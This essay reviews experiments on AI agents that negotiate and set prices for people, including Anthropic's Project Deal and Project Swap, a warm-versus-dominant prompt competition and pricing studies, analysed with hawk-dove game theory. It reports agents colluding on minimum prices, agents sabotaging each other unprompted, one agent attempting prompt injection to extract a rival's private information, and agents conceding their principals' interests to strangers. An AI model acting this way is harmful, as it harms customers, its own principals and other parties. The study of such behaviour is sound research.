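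Some employees wanted a friendly agent that wouldn't haggle with their colleagues. Others wanted an aggressive one, and one employee told the agent to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood of a sale or the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference was not significant.

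That adjustment may have removed part of what the study was looking for. In the game with $100 to divide, a hawkish order sets a high minimum, which the agent can insist on politely. Similarly, a seller who asks $26 more for the same lamp has sent a tougher agent. But sellers with better lamps also ask for more, so it is hard to tell from asking prices alone whether the agent is tougher or the lamp is better.

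The test of instructions was also weaker than the test of models. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so it could compare the same person, with the same things to sell, under both models. But people chose their own instructions and kept them in every run, so measuring the effect of toughness means comparing different people with different belongings. With 69 people, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

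The choice of model made a clear difference. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among items that sold at least twice across the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (the median price was $12). The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus opened at $60 and attracted several bidders, while Haiku opened at $40 and a buyer negotiated the price down, so some of Opus's apparent skill may just be a higher opening price.

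If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus and these two effects simply added up, they would almost cancel out, and the average price would rise by about 23 cents. The incentives are similar to those in a delegation race, although a better agent isn't a distorted one. Each user gains at someone else's expense by paying for a stronger model, and much of the advantage disappears when everyone does. The extra deals might be a real benefit, unless Opus users were only making deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

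Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. 28 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The agents did follow their instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one. In one negotiation, it offered $55 for a folding bike priced at about $75, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65. If agents generally met halfway, a buyer could save $5 by opening $10 lower, but a seller could win it back by opening $10 higher, leaving the price where it started. One negotiation doesn't prove that agents do this, but it suggests how aggressive instructions could change the conversation a lot while barely affecting the price.

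### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on a trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare the principal's preferences with what the agent believed they were.

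Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Because the people and books stayed the same, it could compare tougher agents with milder ones, which Project Deal did not do.

The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But this time, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese news outlet relaying the Financial Times. Its account doesn't include the size of the advantage or how people fared when every agent was ruthless.

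Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately gave way, accepting books lower on their person's list so that every agent in the experiment could get a book. This is much closer to the behavior the theory requires than anything the Berlin managers did. If it is typical, a hawkish instruction should work better on AI agents than a sales bonus worked on students.

An agent that brings its reader a worse book to help strangers is dovish rather than loyal, because it is pursuing something other than its reader's interests. This complicates the comparison, since a ruthless agent that beats it may only be doing what a loyal agent would have done. The Dutch experiment had the same problem with human agents, who were softer than their contracts implied.

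We can't tell from the size of a ruthless agent's advantage whether ruthless agents are good for the whole market, as an invented example shows. Ann and Cal both want Bob's book most, and it is worth 10 points to either of them. Each would settle for the other's book, worth 6, and Bob is happy with either of theirs. If both agents are willing to take second choice, they toss a coin for Bob's book, and Ann and Cal can each expect 8 points on average. If only Ann's agent is ruthless, Ann gets 10 and Cal gets 6. If both agents are ruthless, one person gets Bob's book and the other gets nothing new because their agent refuses the second choice, so each can expect 5 on average.

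Here b is 2, so an experiment that put one ruthless agent into a mild market would find that being ruthless helps. But b + e is −1, so against another ruthless agent, being ruthless does worse than being mild. This is the hawk-dove pattern, which isn't a trap by the strict definition. People who all write "be ruthless" without knowing what the others have written could still end up with 5 points each.

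Anthropic concluded that the agents' limited knowledge of their readers did more harm on the trading floors than the way they traded. After the chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its reader's 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50 per cent. If every pair mattered equally, an agent that always won the book it preferred would help its reader 61 times in 100 and hurt them 39 times, for a net gain of 22. An agent that knew its reader's taste perfectly would have a net gain of 100.

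An agent that bargains hard for the wrong book doesn't help its user much, which may be one reason the ruthless instruction had so little effect. That effect could grow as agents learn more about the people they act for, because each bargaining victory will then be worth more to the user, and so will an instruction to win more.

### Warm and dominant agents

Michelle Vaccaro, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, and colleagues tested instructions on a much larger scale in a competition. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times over matters including leases and employment contracts. Some instructions were warm and others dominant, and the researchers scored the agents on both qualities.

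*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of negotiation. In a distributive negotiation, the sides split a fixed amount, as when they haggle over a price. An integrative negotiation covers several issues, so both sides can gain if each concedes what matters less to it. For example, a tenant might accept a longer lease in return for lower rent.

When negotiations ended in a deal, dominant agents took more than warm agents. But warm agents reached deals more often, so they gained more overall in integrative negotiations.

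A dominant agent can get more from each deal and still earn less overall. Suppose it gets $60 out of $100 when there is a deal but reaches one only 70 per cent of the time, while a warm agent gets $48 and reaches a deal 95 per cent of the time. The dominant agent averages $42 per negotiation and the warm one about $46. Someone who looked only at completed deals would choose the dominant agent and earn less. Users are likely to make this mistake because they see a good price when a deal closes, and when one falls through it looks like the other side's fault.

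This is the best evidence so far that toughness makes AI agents lose deals, which is how both sides could end up worse off. But the competitors weren't assigned a style, and people who think to write a warm prompt may also write a clearer or better prepared one. Some of the apparent benefit of warmth could come from that clarity or preparation.

An agent's average score also covers all the opponents it met. To find b + c + e, we would need to sort the negotiations by both agents' scores and look at those between two dominant agents. If dominant agents do well against warm opponents but badly against each other, the average hides the poor results that make a race dangerous.

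Some agents also used tactics that no human manager could. 凤凰网 reports that in one negotiation, an agent tried to get the other side to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means inserting text that the other agent may mistake for a command. If this works, the attacker gains without the rival deciding to give way, so the slope of a reaction function doesn't predict the result. Developers can train models to resist prompt injection, but they have no similar fix for an agent that won't take less than $70.

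### Which model bargains best

Other researchers compare models instead of instructions. *PieArena* (2026) ranks language agents in realistic negotiation scenarios. *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 2026) relays a university announcement about a study of which of five leading models comes out ahead when two agents bargain, and why. The announcement doesn't name the models or the winner.

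Rankings like these are useful to someone choosing an agent, but a ranking by money won could rate two models about equally even though they win in different ways. One may do well by spotting trades that suit both sides, while another does well by refusing offers its user would have been glad to accept. If everyone adopted the first model, people would get better deals on average, whereas more deals would fail if everyone adopted the second.

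*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a model's advantage depends on the pairing and isn't a fixed property of the model, so a model that does well in a single ranking may not bargain well against everyone. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got only 37.9 per cent of the gains from trade and the seller got the rest. The same model therefore looks weaker as a buyer than as a seller.

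GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated with one another, each acting sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The negotiations varied in the type of buyer, who made the first proposal and how patient the agents were. All 1,440 ended in agreement, so the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.2 per cent.

That looks reassuring, because agents that always settle can lose very little in a race to be tough, although delay makes a deal worth less to an impatient side. But letting a model bargain as it naturally does is a much gentler test than ordering it to hold out for $70. The buyer and seller in Crawford's model also settle reliably until someone gives such an order and it stays in force.

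### High prices that nobody ordered

AI agents that set prices often compete too little, rather than too hard as in the cases so far, and their customers pay more as a result. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two experiments that found this. In the first, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. In the second, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking wording in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose.

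One version of the instructions told the agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another came close to a hawkish instruction, reminding them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. When both firms' agents had the second version, prices and profits were lower than when both had the first, though prices were still above the competitive level.

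When both firms used tougher agents, they earned less than when both used mild ones. This would be a trap only if a firm also gained by using the tougher wording when its rival used it, and in the standard model of price competition the firm wouldn't gain.

The experiments also show that a, the result with loyal agents, has to be measured rather than taken from theory. Suppose that in the earlier example of two brands, two loyal AI agents drift up to the cartel price, and each owner earns $1,800. If both owners then switched to the hawkish contract with a profit weight of 0.7, customers would benefit from lower prices, but each owner's profit would fall to $1,408. That is a loss of $392, compared with $192 if they had started from ordinary competition.

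More recent models behave similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars"* (2026) reports that profit-seeking agents soon agreed on minimum prices when they could talk privately. Removing the private channel didn't prevent this, because the agents could still match the prices in one another's public listings.

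Regulators can use a private message about minimum prices as evidence, but matching a rival's public price is something honest shopkeepers do every day.

### Conflicts that nobody ordered

Anthropic's August experiments also produced the opposite failure. Several agents had incompatible jobs on one computer system, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Once they noticed one another, they concluded that the others were interfering deliberately and began to sabotage each other's work, though nobody had told them to compete. Some agents later backed down, apologised, arranged a truce and asked for a human to resolve the conflict.

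The principals could lose as much here as in a delegation race, but this wasn't one, because no principal had distorted an agent's objective. It does show that an agent can act hawkishly even when its instructions contain no hawkish language. A study that compared "tough" with "neutral" instructions in a setting like this might find little difference, because the neutral agents would already be fighting.

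Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model, with similar instructions, tend to make the same choices. This is a disadvantage when the two sides need to choose differently, as when only one of them can have Bob's book. In the hawk-dove example, where each side independently sent a hawk two times in three, each principal's expected payoff was about 0.67. If the two sides sent hawks just as often but always made the same choice, each would have an expected payoff of 0, because one side would never give way to the other.

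### What the experiments have measured

Nearly all the named models now have newer versions. Project Deal used Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the agents in the August conflicts included Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026) lists the release of Opus 5 in July 2026, Mythos 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 by late September. OpenAI and Google have also replaced GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A newer model may carry out a hawkish order more exactly, which would make the order more profitable, but a newer opponent may also be better at calling a bluff. The size of any of these effects is therefore unreliable, and even the direction could change.

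The results bear on the parts of the test as follows:

| What the test needs | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Result with two loyal agents (a) | Pricing agents charge more than the competitive price; agents with clashing tasks can end up in conflict |
| Gain from a tough instruction (b, roughly) | None that Project Deal could detect; a slight advantage in Project Swap |
| Failed deals | More common for less warm agents in Vaccaro's competition; none in 1,440 negotiations between leading models |
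| Result when both agents are tough (a + b + c + e) | Lower profits for two pricing agents with wording that favoured undercutting |
| Whether the other agent gives way | Some cooperative agents in Project Swap did, to make sure everyone got a book |

Whether there is a trap depends on what happens when both agents are tough. The table's only entry for that case is about setting prices, where the theory doesn't predict a trap. Checking for one in bargaining means comparing trading floors where every agent was ruthless with those where every agent was loyal, by how well people's new books suited them and how many people ended up without one.
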